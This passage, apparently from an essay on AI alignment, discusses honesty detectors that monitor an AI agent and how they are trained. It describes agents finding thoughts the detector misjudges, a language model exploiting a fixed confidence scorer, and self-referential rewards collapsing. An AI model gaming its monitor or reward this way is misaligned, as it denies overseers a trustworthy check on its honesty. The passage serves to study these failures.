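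An engineer could copy this by updating an honesty reader only on cases where the truth is known and leaving it unchanged otherwise. That would keep the reader from learning the wrong things, but the agent could still find thoughts that the reader misjudges, as the language model did with the fixed copy that scored its confidence. People don't seem to get around their own compassion so thoroughly, although they sometimes avoid thinking about those they have hurt. Byrnes hasn't established whether this is because of how the detector learns or because a person doesn't spend millions of trials looking for its mistakes.

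Updating the reader more often isn't enough if the new information comes from the agent. The confidence score that changed along with the model stayed current, but it reflected only the model's own opinion, and He and colleagues found that rewards of this kind eventually collapse. They had better early results with rewards that rely on an outside check, in tasks where verifying an answer is easier than finding one. A proof or a computer program can be tested this way, but it is much harder to test a model's statement that it has no plans to deceive anyone.
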